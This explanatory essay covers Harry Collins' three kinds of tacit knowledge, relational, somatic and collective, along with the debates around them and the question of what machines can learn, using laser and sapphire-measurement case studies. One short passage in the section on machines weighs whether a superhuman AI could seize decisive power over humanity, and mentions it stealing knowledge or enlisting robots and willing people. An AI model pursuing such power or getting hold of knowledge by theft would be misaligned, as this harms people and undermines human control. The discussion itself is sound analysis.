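# Collins' three kinds of tacit knowledge and what machines can acquire of them

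## Tacit knowledge and Collins' three kinds

Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but have not put, or cannot put, into words or instructions. The physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi named the idea in the mid-twentieth century. It has since spread to management, education, medicine and the debate about artificial intelligence, where writers often cite it as something computers lack. The British sociologist Harry Collins, who has studied how scientists pass on their skills since the early 1970s, thinks the term covers three different things. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he distinguishes relational tacit knowledge, which people could state but have not; somatic tacit knowledge, which depends on the human body and brain; and collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a society. A machine might acquire one kind but not another, so the claim that AI lacks tacit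 knowledge is unclear unless it specifies which kind.

### What "cannot tell" means

Polanyi started *The Tacit Dimension* from the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can recognize an acquaintance's face among a thousand strangers, or even a million, usually without knowing how they do it. Polanyi admitted that it is hard to say exactly what the remark means, and *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, by the philosopher Tim Thornton (2013), shows why. "Cannot tell" might mean cannot tell at this moment or cannot ever tell. It might also mean that a person can describe each feature of the face but not all of them together, or that they cannot describe even the individual features.

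Collins distinguishes eight meanings of "cannot", as the physician Stephen Henry notes in a review for the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011). Three of them matter most, and Collins' three kinds of tacit knowledge follow them fairly closely. In the first and mildest, people have not yet told what they know. A witness who "can't describe" a suspect often manages quite well once a police artist asks about chins and hairlines. In the second, the people who have the knowledge cannot tell it because they cannot observe what their own brains are doing, though somebody else might find out. Engineers have built machines that recognise faces, for example, without any witness explaining how it is done. In the third, nobody could ever write the knowledge down in full, whatever instruments they used. Knowing whether a smile is out of place at a particular funeral may be like that, since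 the answer depends on who is smiling, who has died and what the mourners are used to.

### How Collins reached the division

Collins recalls in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to Henry and a second reviewer, that his first paper, published in 1974, followed scientists who were learning to build a new kind of laser. In his master's dissertation, he had already described that process as more like learning a language than gathering separate bits of information, an idea he took from the historian Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. He had never heard of Polanyi until a referee told him he was writing about tacit knowledge, and he then changed the paper's subtitle. The label helped readers find the paper but also misled them, because Polanyi's subject was personal knowledge, while Collins wanted to know what groups know and how that knowledge spreads.

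Decades later, Collins thought he knew all about tacit knowledge and told people that the first draft of a book on it would take about four weeks. It took two years of daily work and dozens of drafts. To finish it, he had to work out what explicit knowledge is before he could say what tacit knowledge lacks, and half of the book deals with that. He also realised that all his previous writing on the subject had "confounded" the three kinds, and that he could untangle them only by first separating out the relational kind, an idea so simple that he had overlooked it.

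An attempt to copy an instrument from its published description may fail only because the description left out something that could have been said in one sentence. Until Collins separated such omissions from knowledge that nobody could state, any failure of this kind looked like evidence of a deep limit on language. Once he had set the omissions aside, he could ask what kept the remaining knowledge from being stated, and he found two separate obstacles, the body and society.

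### The three kinds

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge left unsaid because of secrecy, oversight or circumstance, though any piece of it could be stated. For example, a host who lends a guest a house key may not think to mention that the guest must pull the front door hard while turning the key. The host has done this for years, and the guest doesn't know there is anything to ask. Collins calls this "mismatched saliences". Trade secrets are also relational tacit knowledge. Collins claims only that people can make such knowledge explicit a bit at a time, since no host could list everything that some guest might one day need to know.

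The science educator Keith Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of the book, doubts that this is tacit knowledge at all. If I know something and don't tell you, Taber argues, it is explicit knowledge for me and ignorance for you. That seems right about secrets but less so about the door, because the host may never have put the trick into words, even privately, and may notice it only when the guest calls from the doorstep. Collins also has a practical reason for keeping the category. Until somebody says the thing, a newcomer can learn it only by spending time with a person who knows it, as with the other kinds.

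Somatic tacit knowledge is skill that people can acquire only by practice because of how human bodies and brains work. Taber's example is walking. He can walk to the library but could not describe the sequence of muscle contractions involved. A physiologist might be able to, and an engineer might then build legs that follow the description. For this reason Collins counts somatic knowledge, like relational knowledge, as explainable in principle. But the explanation would be of no use to a toddler, who still has to learn to walk by practice.

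Collective tacit knowledge is a society's shared, changing sense of what is appropriate, which people acquire by taking part in that society. For example, how late a guest may arrive for an eight o'clock dinner differs between Zurich and Buenos Aires, and between an old friend's flat and an employer's house, and what was polite thirty years ago may seem stiff today. Locals hardly think about it. A foreigner can be told a rule but will still need to know when it doesn't apply.

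Collins calls the relational kind weak, the somatic kind medium and the collective kind strong, according to how far each resists being made explicit. This ranking does not reflect how hard each kind is to learn. Nearly every child becomes fluent in a language, which Collins classes as collective, while very few adults learn to walk a tightrope, which is somatic. Henry reads the book as showing that collective knowledge can never become wholly explicit. Collins is more careful in his 2011 reply, written about a decade before computers could hold an ordinary conversation. He writes that people cannot explicate it "as far as we can foresee", meaning that small steps from present knowledge won't get there, but he allows that some genius may produce a science of the social tomorrow.

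Thornton's more basic objection is that the ranking grades tasks rather than anyone's knowledge of them. Skilled typists find the keys without thinking. On Collins' account, their knowledge becomes less tacit if an engineer builds a typing machine, even though nothing about the typists has changed. This objection is hard to answer as a point about the word "knowledge", but it matters less when the question is what machines can do, because the aim then is to grade tasks.

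### How the kinds mix

Almost every real skill combines more than one kind of tacit knowledge. A woman cycling across a city at rush hour uses somatic knowledge to stay upright, making small corrections that she could not describe and whose physics is the same in Cardiff as in Beijing. At a junction, a driver flashes his headlights at her. In Britain that usually means "after you", while in Italy it more likely means that the driver is coming through. She has to judge whether he is being courteous or impatient, how small a gap she can take without being rude, and whether the man at the kerb is about to step out because he assumes that bicycles stop. Collins classes this sense of how to move among other people in traffic as collective knowledge. The route usually involves relational knowledge too. For example, every regular rider may avoid a drain cover that gets slippery in the rain, but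 nobody has told her about it.

The ability to balance on a bicycle and the ability to handle traffic can exist separately. A circus bear can balance but could not cope with the traffic at a junction, while a taxi driver who never learned to ride could read that traffic from the back of a tandem.

A learner, however, cannot tell the three kinds apart. In her first week the cyclist wobbles, drivers hoot at her, she skids on the drain cover, and she puts all of it down to inexperience. The remedy for each is more riding, preferably behind someone who knows the way. Collins thinks nobody had distinguished the kinds before probably because they mostly occur together and feel the same to the person who has or lacks them.

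Charles Lowney, a philosopher and the second of the two reviewers, offered a master craftsman's skill as an example of relational knowledge and raised a trained fighter's inventive reactions as a difficulty for the somatic kind. Collins answered that the craftsman and the fighter each draw on all three kinds, so the kinds do not classify people or trades. He pointed out that one way to win a martial arts bout would be to hit the opponent over the head with a baseball bat. That would not be a right move, but studying the fighter's reflexes would not explain why.

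Henry applied Collins' division to conversations in his own profession, medicine. He and his colleagues filmed routine visits, then played the recordings back to the doctors and patients and asked about their thoughts and actions. Most of the comments concerned relational knowledge, in this case things the doctor or patient had not noticed at the time. A few doctors mentioned adjusting their tone of voice, which Henry tentatively classed as somatic. One patient was satisfied with her doctor because he was much kinder than her last one, a judgement that relies on collective knowledge of what counts as kindness in a doctor. These results are a poor guide to how much of each kind a consultation involves, because Henry had nearly finished the study before he read Collins, and interviews mostly capture knowledge that people can put into words.

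### Salutes and greetings

Before the 2010 book, Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch drew a related distinction between two kinds of action in *The Shape of Actions* (Collins and Kusch 1999). An action is mimeomorphic if people reproduce it by repeating the same movements. The standard example is a salute, which a soldier on parade tries to perform the same way each time. An action is polimorphic if its movements must change with the social situation, as they do in a greeting. Someone who says "Good morning, how are you?" to a colleague has greeted her, but if he repeats it with the same smile ten minutes later, and again ten minutes after that, he is no longer greeting her. The spelling of "polimorphic", with an "i", is a pun on *polis*, the Greek word for a city and its citizens.

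The distinction between mimeomorphic and polimorphic actions doesn't depend on difficulty. A golf swing takes years to learn, but it is mimeomorphic because the golfer wants the same swing every time. The movements alone don't always distinguish the two kinds either, since a raised hand may be a salute or a wave. Even the salute has a polimorphic setting, because the recruit must know whom to salute and that saluting a brother at breakfast would be taken as a joke.

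The distinction matters for machines because a device can reproduce a mimeomorphic action by copying its movements, without understanding anything. A device that copies the movements of a greeting will still say good morning at twenty past nine. To know when the greeting is appropriate, it would need collective tacit knowledge, or something that does the same job. In the 2010 book, Collins places polimorphic actions "outside the domain of the explicable". Taber finds this too bold. If people can detect the cues that tell them what is appropriate, he suggests, somebody could in principle codify those cues and program them into a machine. Collins answers that the knowledge belongs to the collective, so a programmer could not extract it from any one person.

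Taber's suggestion assumes that somebody has to write the cues down first. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, don't need such a list, because they learn from vast amounts of text that people wrote for other purposes. Collins has since studied these models with co-authors who include two physicists, in Collins, Grote and colleagues' *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026).

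### Two questions about machines

A machine acquires a kind of knowledge, as the term is used here, when it becomes able to do what people do with that knowledge. Collins would not say that machines or animals "know" anything, because they do not share human social life, but he readily grants that they can do things. Which of the three kinds a machine could acquire may depend a good deal on whether it has a body. A system that learns only from text, images and recordings can take in whatever people have said or shown, while a robot that learns partly from its own movements can practise.

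Real cases are harder to classify than simple examples. *The Relic Condition* (2026) describes chatbots that reconstruct a scholar's ways of reasoning from the scholar's publications. It classes what they recover as mainly relational, since scholars could state these rules but rarely do. Yet the recovered items include thresholds for evaluating work, which scholars leave unstated because their peers already share the context. A standard shared by a community in this way looks a lot like collective knowledge. The classification determines whether the chatbots have begun to acquire collective knowledge, the strong kind of tacit knowledge, or only knowledge that nobody had written down.

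The other question is whether tacit knowledge would limit an AI's power. Some people argue that an AI of superhuman intelligence could gain decisive power over humanity. One reply is that it could not, because so much of what people can do has never been written down. The strength of that reply depends on which kind of tacit knowledge the AI would need, and for what. An AI that lacked relational knowledge could ask for it, steal it or find it by trial and error. One that lacked somatic skill would need robots, or people willing to do the manual work. Collective knowledge, if Collins is right, comes only from taking part in a society, so an AI that needed it would first have to find a way to take part in one.

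## Writing knowledge down, building it into a machine, and letting a machine learn it

Calling a skill tacit does not settle whether a machine could have it. A greengrocer who picks out ripe melons by tapping them might be able to put some of this skill into words and tell a new assistant to listen for a deeper note. An engineer might measure the taps, work out which pitch goes with ripeness, and build a sorting device that uses it. Or somebody might record ten thousand taps, note how each melon tasted, and leave a program to find the pattern. This last method does not require anyone to know beforehand what a ripe melon sounds like, and the features of the sound that the program relies on may remain unknown even afterwards.

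For any skill, we can ask whether people can state it, whether engineers can build a machine that does the job, and whether a machine can learn the job without anyone stating it. For decades these questions were easy to treat as one, because programmers had to write out the steps that a computer took. Collins' account of explicit knowledge deals fairly well with stating and building, but less well with learning.

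### Strings and the four senses of "explicable"

Collins' account starts with strings, his term for any physical things with a pattern in them, such as ink on a page, vibrating air or the marks that waves leave on a beach. A string has no meaning of its own. The word "exit" over a door is just a shape until someone who reads English looks at it. Collins told his reviewers in the Polanyi Society's journal that he had wanted a word so general that it meant almost nothing, and that "thing" or even "grom" might have been a better choice. He avoided "symbol" because a symbol already means something. An explanation of how knowledge becomes explicit would be circular if it started with objects that already had meaning.

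For Collins, explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can pass on through strings in the right circumstances. Success depends heavily on those circumstances, including what the reader already knows. A recipe in Hungarian is no use to a cook who reads only English, and a cook who does read Hungarian may still fail if she doesn't know how thick a "thick" batter should be. Collins admits he can't explain why one string lends itself to a particular reading better than another. He uses the word "affordance" for this and calls the word a conceptual bandage.

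Collins then lists four ways knowledge can become explicit. Elaboration means supplying a longer string, such as a recipe with an added paragraph about batter. Transformation means changing a string into one the reader can use, for example by decoding a secret message into plain English. Mechanisation means building a machine that does what people do. Explanation means giving a scientific account of how something is done.

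Cycling illustrates both explanation and mechanisation. Polanyi worked out that a rider who starts to tip must steer into a curve on the side of the tilt, and that the radius of the curve should be proportional to v²/α, where v is the rider's speed and α is the angle of imbalance. A faster rider needs a gentler curve, and a rider who has tipped further needs a tighter one. Nobody rides by calculating this, because there isn't time. But the formula is an explanation, and a robot with quick enough reactions might use it to stay upright, which would be mechanisation. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes a *New Scientist* article in which Collins concluded that this part of bike-riding is "not quite so tacit after all".

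These four senses help different people. The longer recipe helps the cook, but Polanyi's formula helps only the person building the robot. So someone who claims that a skill "can be made explicit" may mean that a learner could simply be told how to do it, or only that an engineer could some day reproduce it. Collins says that he put the list together "with a lot of sweat and a pick and shovel", and that he would be happier with a theory that made it obvious why there are four senses and not three or five.

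### Thornton's objection

Thornton's complaint that Collins grades tasks, rather than people's knowledge of them, applies to cycling as well as typing. On Collins' account, once a robot can balance, a cyclist's skill counts as less tacit, even though she rides as before. Thornton calls this "action at a distance" and traces it to Collins' use of strings. Polanyi contrasted tacit knowledge with what people can put into words, and by that standard the robot is irrelevant, because the cyclist still can't say how she balances. But strings are patterned matter, and Collins accepts that turning one string into another is ordinary cause and effect. If string transformation also counts as making something explicit, then every mechanism, including the human body, already looks explicit, and *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions what is left to be tacit. *When Tacit is Not Tacit Enough*, a critique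 that draws on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, also treats strings as a symptom of a flaw in how Collins divides the tacit from the explicit.

Collins does have a case for separating what is difficult about a task from what is difficult for humans. Skilled typists slow down when they attend to the keys, but he regards this as a limit with "everything to do with us and nothing to do with the task". He also gives the example of cycling on the Moon, where a bicycle would topple more slowly. A rider there might have time to follow an instruction that is useless on Earth, though the task of balancing would be much the same. Somebody who can ride a bicycle knows how to ride it, and Collins thinks it seems puzzling to call such a tacit skill knowledge only because philosophers treat stating things as the model for knowing them.

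In a reply in the Polanyi Society's journal, Collins also added a condition that the book had left out. He wrote that nobody would build a machine unless they could use and interpret it, and that this is why building one makes something explicit. The condition partly answers the worry that everything in nature counts as explicit, since nobody built a tree, but it doesn't answer the complaint about action at a distance. Collins conceded in the same reply that he wanted to treat knowledge as "stuff", independent of human experience, while also holding that only humans know anything, and that this was "not quite squared-away".

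Five years later, Collins (2016) tried to reconcile this in *Knowledge and what it says on the tin*, which compares societies to tins of paint and people to objects dipped in them. The knowledge is in the tin, but the paint shows its colour only on a human being. So a society can be where knowledge is located without itself knowing anything. The comparison suits the English language or table manners, which no single person knows in full. It suits balance much less well, because a cyclist could still balance if everyone else vanished. Thornton's objection is therefore strongest against Collins' account of bodily skill. One can avoid the confusion, though, by saying that engineers have mechanised cycling and that cyclists still can't say how they do it, which can both be true.

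### Expert systems

In the 1980s many engineers tried to build working machines directly from what experts told them, and called the results expert systems. The usual method was to interview a specialist, write down the specialist's rules, and encode them. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) define these systems as programs that apply substantial knowledge of a specific area to solving problems. They thought that such programs often succeeded because of their narrow focus, and were already warning about unrealistic expectations.

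In 1974 researchers turned an operator's spoken advice about running a small steam engine directly into a program. One rule, which *Advanced Information Systems* reproduces, was roughly to cut the heat sharply if the pressure was far too high and wasn't already dropping at a fair rate. The program used fuzzy logic, a way of computing with words like "big" that can be true to a degree. The project was a study of machine learning, and the researchers added the spoken rules to give their learning machine a start.

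Expertise about steam pressure is easy to draw out because a gauge measures the pressure. AI researchers generally regarded drawing out expertise as extremely onerous, according to *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* by d'Agapeyeff, who worked for a company that built these systems. d'Agapeyeff thought the researchers were too gloomy, and suggested that the job might be fairly simple, rather difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise. Collins' three kinds of tacit knowledge later offered one reason why the difficulty varies. An interviewer can draw out things an expert merely hasn't mentioned, but will learn little by asking someone how they keep their balance.

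As well as studying expert systems, Collins built one, called CRYSTAL, with colleagues at the University of Bath to teach people to grow specialised semiconductor crystals. He thought of artificial intelligence as a natural laboratory for anyone who studies knowledge, because trying to put knowledge into a computer makes questions about it more precise. Ennals recounts in *Book Reviews* that Collins learned that such a machine depends on what experts can say about their knowledge, and that extracting the rules of a craft is different from learning to practise it. For example, a rule might tell the grower to lower the temperature when the melt looks unsettled, which someone who has grown crystals for years can recognise but a beginner may not.

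Collins thought that the part of expertise nobody can state causes insoluble problems for expert systems only if people expect non-experts to use them. An expert can supply the missing part without noticing. Ennals remarked that this conclusion would pose problems for companies selling expert systems, presumably because a customer who already has the expertise has less reason to buy one.

Rules taken from interviews have a further weakness when the subject is social. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) argues that the programmers were describing social life from the outside, whereas people act on what they know from within it. The programs failed when questioners tested whether they knew such things as when it is legitimate to break a rule. They were also "frozen in time", so somebody had to keep updating the rules by hand as speakers changed and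 their language changed with them.

### Repair

Collins argues that machines work as well as they do, despite containing so little of what experts know, because of repair, the unnoticed work people do to correct or complete what a machine produces. According to the publisher's description of his 1990 book, *Artificial Experts*, a machine can mimic us if we "help it out, or overlook its mistakes".

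Even a pocket calculator depends on its users' tacit knowledge. If you divide 7 by 11 on one that keeps eight digits, then multiply the answer by 11, the display may show 6.9999996. Most people read that as 7 without noticing that they have corrected an error. If a man converts his height of five feet nine inches into centimetres, the calculator gives 175.26, but he writes 175 on a form because nobody states a person's height to a tenth of a millimetre. If he were cutting a steel rod, he might want every digit, and nothing in the calculator distinguishes the two cases. Nor does anything in it register that one member of a party of seven is a baby, so the others have to know not to divide the restaurant bill by seven.

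People also repair each other's speech all the time, so repairing a machine's output takes them almost no effort, and it is easy to credit the machine with the whole performance. Their repairs become noticeable when nobody is there to make them. In *Computer says*, a review of Collins' book *Artifictional Intelligence*, Timms (2018) retells how Collins came across airline ticketing systems that did not recognise "Harry" and "Harold" Collins as the same man. A clerk would have sorted this out in seconds. A fair test of a machine therefore has to record who read its output and what they corrected, especially if the aim is to find out what the machine could do alone.

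### What neural networks change

Unlike an expert system, a neural network doesn't need a rule that somebody has stated. It is a program made of many simple linked units, and training adjusts the strength of the links. As Collins describes it, the network starts with random guesses about, for example, whether a pattern of dots is the letter A. Some form of supervision marks the better guesses, the training procedure adjusts the links to make such guesses more likely, and the cycle repeats until performance is good, without anyone having to say what makes a pattern an A.

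People still contribute to what a network learns. In many projects they label the examples, and a worker who labels a photograph "dog" uses her ability to recognise dogs without describing it. Collins quotes the computer scientist Alan Blackwell, who points out that thousands of people were paid pennies for such labels, so that the machine's performance "appears human because it is human". Unlabelled material may already contain patterns that people created, such as those that writers of printed English put there while thinking about other matters. Collins calls learning from these patterns "implicit supervision". In both cases the trainers collect the results of a skill without needing anyone to describe it, so the network avoids the problem that defeated the interviewers.

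Chess illustrates the difference between these possibilities. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and for decades the best-known critic of AI, predicted that no computer would beat a grandmaster, because grandmasters take in the board as a whole, in a way they can't fully explain, while programs of the time worked through a tree of moves and counter-moves that soon grew too large. But searching only a little further down the tree, and combining the search with a way of estimating who stood better, was enough to win. Programmers could state every step of that method even though no one could state the grandmaster's. Later, as Collins relates, neural networks became unbeatable by playing millions of games against themselves in a day or two and learning which moves led to victory. Programmers had to supply only the rules of the game, not a method for choosing good moves.

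Dreyfus held that computers could never drive, because the skill could not be laid out as instructions. Collins held that they would not drive through traffic to a destination, because traffic calls for social knowledge that no algorithm captures. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, notes that self-driving cars now do this and asks whether Dreyfus and Collins were wrong. He answers "Not really", because he thinks they had identified skills that do resist reduction to rules. That answer is generous, since both forecasts failed. Both men wrongly inferred that no machine would perform a skill that nobody could write down.

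Collins's criticism of AI has changed with the technology. A chapter title in his 2018 book *Artifictional Intelligence* described deep learning, the training of large neural networks, as producing "precedent-based, pattern-recognising computers". In 2024 he wrote that recent developments "have shifted the focus of the sociological critique", because the machines are undergoing "something much closer to human socialisation". Socialisation is the process of becoming fluent in a group's ways by living or working within it. He had earlier complained that AI replaced socialisation with rule-following. He now accepts that a language model picks up language in a far more human way than its predecessors did, and he criticises it for missing parts of a human upbringing.

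Lowney thinks that a trained network does not make the skill explicit, though by the mechanisation test it seems to, since a machine now does the job. Programmers cannot directly access the functions of the hidden layers between the network's inputs and outputs, and any rule people later offer to describe what the network does tends to need more refinements as exceptions turn up. In his view, this closely resembles the human case. A brown belt may follow instructions for months before finding out how to put the power of the hips into a punch, and the instructions never quite describe what the body ends up doing.

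Collins argues that training a network is like conditioning an animal, and that the finished network can run on an ordinary digital computer. He therefore sees it as one more mechanism, no more inexplicable than "cats and dogs—or trees and sieves". But he added the condition that a machine's builders can use and interpret it, and a large network is much easier to use than to interpret. It seems better to say that training mechanises a skill but may leave it unexplained. When Collins drew up his list, building a machine usually meant that somebody understood how it did the job, so there was little practical reason to distinguish mechanisation from explanation.

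### Five channels

Unstated knowledge can reach a human or machine learner through at least five channels: being told, reading traces, watching, trial and error, and belonging to a group. Some are open to a disembodied learner, meaning an AI system that has no body and learns from text, images and recordings. Others may require a person or an embodied learner, meaning an AI system that controls a robot and learns partly from its own movements.

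The simplest way to acquire knowledge that nobody has written down is to be told it. This may happen when a learner asks, or when a teacher sees a mistake and explains it, but the learner has to know what to ask or the teacher has to notice what is missing. A teacher can also correct a learner without giving a reason. When trainers at OpenAI ranked ChatGPT's answers from better to worse, the ranking reflected their judgement of what a good answer is, though they didn't have to explain it.

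Traces are whatever people leave behind while doing something else, such as letters, computer code, maintenance logs or a finished chair. Language models learn chiefly from these. Collins saw a small example of such learning on his laptop. He had invented a place called "typlop grubston" to illustrate a string of words that no one would ever write. After he typed a few sentences about its beautiful mountains, he began the name again and the word processor offered to finish it, though nobody had programmed the name into it. But traces contain only what happened to get into them. Collins (2000) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* that Western laboratories took twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement of how well sapphire keeps vibrating, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge. He stresses how much personal contact between the scientists mattered.

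Watching provides some of what traces leave out. An apprentice who stands beside a baker sees the order of the work and when she stops kneading, but not how the dough feels at that point. A disembodied learner can do a good deal of this watching through video if somebody filmed the right thing, but it can't ask the baker to turn around and show what the camera missed.

Trial and error can produce knowledge that no teacher has. The chess networks found strong moves by playing, without copying grandmasters. This method requires some sign of success or failure, and enough attempts. Chess supplies both, since every game ends in a result and a computer can play a great many games. A learner without a body can practise in the same way on anything that runs inside a computer. Learning to ride a bicycle requires a body and involves some falls. Learning how late to arrive at dinner is harder still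 by this method, because hosts rarely tell guests that they have misjudged it, and a guest who keeps experimenting runs out of attempts when the invitations stop.

Membership means taking part in a group's life for long enough to absorb its ways. Collins gives the example of his two grandchildren, who will learn English without intending to. If they later want to learn French, they may go to classes, but to become fluent they should live for a while among French people. They would move to France deliberately but absorb most of the language there without noticing. A member also gets told things, watches others and makes mistakes, so membership includes the other channels, and the open question for machines is how much it adds to them. Membership does help maintain knowledge once it has been acquired. Collins observes that a restaurant run by a newly arrived Italian family may cook as people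 do in Italy, but that the quality won't last more than a generation, because by then the family will have taken on the ways of the society around it.

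## Relational tacit knowledge: what could be said but has not been

Relational tacit knowledge should be the easiest of Collins' three kinds for a machine to acquire, because people could state any piece of it. Yet lacking it can delay even skilled people for a long time. In two cases that Collins studied, physicists with good equipment and access to the published papers could not repeat what colleagues elsewhere had done, though much of what they were missing could have been stated in a sentence or two. Nobody had told them, for several reasons. Those reasons matter for machines because a learner needs one method to uncover a secret and another to find a detail that nobody has noticed.

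### Why people leave things unsaid

In the 2001 version of the sapphire study, Collins listed five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass on when they work side by side. Concealed knowledge is what the expert would rather not reveal or a journal has no room to print. Mismatched salience arises because a difficult experiment has an indefinite number of features that might matter, and the expert and the newcomer attend to different ones. Ostensive knowledge is what one person has to convey to another by pointing, demonstrating or letting them feel it. Unrecognised knowledge consists of details that nobody realises matter. The expert follows them out of habit, and a visitor who copies the habit learns them without either person noticing. Uncognised or uncognisable knowledge covers abilities such as speaking one's native language in well-formed phrases without knowing how.

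In his 2010 book, Collins classes concealed, mismatched, ostensive and unrecognised knowledge as relational. He also adds one more kind, knowledge that would cost too much to write down. His example is an old warehouseman who can find any part a customer describes but couldn't list where everything is. The firm could replace him with numbered racks and a catalogue, but it may decide that keeping him is cheaper. Speaking a native language is not relational knowledge. In 2001 Collins left open whether brain science would one day explain such abilities or whether they were entirely social. In the 2010 book he treats the bodily and social parts separately, as somatic and collective knowledge.

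Ostensive knowledge fits the definition of relational knowledge least well, because it is odd to say that people could state something words can't convey. Collins answers that everything is there to see and describe, but the description would be too complicated for anyone to speak or take in. A sample or a picture may convey it instead, so "could be stated" has to include "could be shown".

As Collins says, concealment is the least philosophically interesting reason that knowledge goes unsaid, but it is common and sometimes deliberate policy. He quotes an account of Japanese pottery workshops in which, when an apprentice asks a question, the master asks why the apprentice hasn't been watching. People there describe learning the craft as stealing the master's secrets. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, treats such secrets as strategic resources in labour and professional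 disputes. For example, if only one mechanic knows how to restart an old press, he has a good reason not to write it down.

### The TEA laser

A TEA laser (for "transversely excited atmospheric") produces its beam in carbon dioxide at roughly atmospheric pressure. At that pressure, an electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this problem in 1968 by using very short electrical pulses that crossed the gas at right angles to the beam. The laboratory kept the work secret for two years and announced it in early 1970. The equipment was ordinary and cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

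In the summer of 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to (*The TEA Set*, 1974). He asked at each one for the names of others, then checked for any he had missed by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looking through grant applications and searching the literature. He interviewed scientists at all seven and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. The laser suited his purpose because it was easy to tell whether a laboratory had got one to work.

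Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the sources included preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited a laboratory with a working laser, telephoned it, or exchanged staff with it. Usually one visit wasn't enough. Every laboratory that taught another had built a working laser itself, and Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

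Some of this was concealment. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Nobody refused visitors outright, but scientists answered whatever a visitor asked and volunteered nothing, so one of them could claim to have told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The tactic uses mismatched salience to keep secrets, since it works only when visitors don't know what to ask.

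The electrodes caused trouble for a different reason. The laboratory that supplied the design gave out equations for their curved shape and left the impression that they had to be machined very accurately. One laboratory found them impossible to make. Another British group had filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. The struggling laboratory lacked only the information that a rough copy would do. Collins reckoned that talking to the others could have saved it perhaps six months and £2,000, but the British universities saw each other as competitors and mostly didn't talk.

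Collins also worked with the physicist Bob Harrison as Harrison built his first TEA laser. Harrison knew that the wires from the top capacitors to the top electrode had to be short, and he made them short by his own standards, but the laser would not work. To get the wires short enough, he eventually had to hang the large, heavy capacitors upside down above the bench in a strong steel frame. Laser builders later understood the importance of the wires' inductance, which limits how fast the current can rise, and Collins reports that eight inches (20 cm) became the accepted maximum length. By then, anyone could pass on in three words what Harrison had worked so hard to find out.

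Other builders had copied short wires from existing lasers "without knowing why". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* uses their case to ask whether unrecognised knowledge is knowledge at all, because if nobody knew that the wire's length mattered, it is hard to say who had the knowledge. This doubt seems justified for the builders who copied, since they had a working laser and just happened to use short wires. Harrison's case is different, because he had the instruction but did not know what counted as short. The distinction matters in practice for machines, because a system that reads every instruction will still misapply "short", while one that copies the whole apparatus will get the length right without any instruction.

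The study covered only a small group of laboratories in a very new field, which Collins thought was unusually well suited to showing his point. It doesn't prove that text could never be enough. He allowed that somebody might reinvent the laser without reading anything, and one British and one French laboratory had a more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians built theirs. Articles also became more detailed, and one included scale drawings, instructions for making a machining tool and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university group decided to build a laser from it, and began by telephoning its authors to ask whether the tolerances were right.

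### The quality factor of sapphire

From about 1980, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals, once set ringing, vibrated for an extraordinarily long time. Physicists wanted such a material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, because a mirror that rings with a very pure tone adds less noise. They measure this purity by the quality factor, Q, and Braginsky's group claimed values up to 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature. Collins reports that until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 5 × 10⁷, although groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had tried.

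Q is 2π times the energy stored in the crystal divided by the energy it loses in one vibration. Suppose the crystal vibrates f times a second, and the size of the vibration falls to 1/e of its starting value, about 37%, in a time τ. Energy goes with the square of the size, so the crystal loses a fraction 2/(fτ) of its energy in each vibration. Dividing 2π by that fraction gives

Q = πfτ.

The crystals vibrated around 40,000 times a second. At that frequency, the Moscow value gives a ring-down time τ of 4 × 10⁸ / (π × 40,000), or about 3,200 seconds (53 minutes). The best Western value gives about 7 minutes.

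Anything that drains energy from the crystal shortens the ring-down. *Technology for the next gravitational wave detectors* (Mitrofanov, Chao and colleagues, 2015) points out that a measured Q reflects all losses, inside the material and outside it. The losses add up as 1/Q, so if a crystal is capable of a Q of 4 × 10⁸ but measures 5 × 10⁷, seven-eighths of the loss comes from somewhere else, such as the thread that holds the crystal, the clamp that holds the thread, or the remaining air. An experimenter could therefore have a crystal as good as Moscow's without knowing it. Overestimating a crystal's quality is much less likely, because few things could feed energy into it at exactly the right frequency by accident.

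The apparatus was simple. The experimenters hung a small sapphire cylinder from a loop of thread around its middle, clamped the ends of the thread above it and pumped out the air. They set the crystal vibrating with an electric field, switched the field off, and used a laser to watch the vibration die away. In the summer of 1998, members of a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group kept working for three weeks with a piece of Russian sapphire and tried twenty different suspensions, but reached a Q of only 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to Checkhov, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece wasn't as good as he had said.

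The Glasgow team still believed him at that point, when an outsider might not have, because they had watched him work and he had been right each time he said a change would make the result better or worse. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire, and in mid-June, after a 90-hour week in the laboratory, they measured a Q of over 10⁸, which is a ring-down of more than 13 minutes. This was lower than the best Moscow figure but far higher than any previous measurement in the West.

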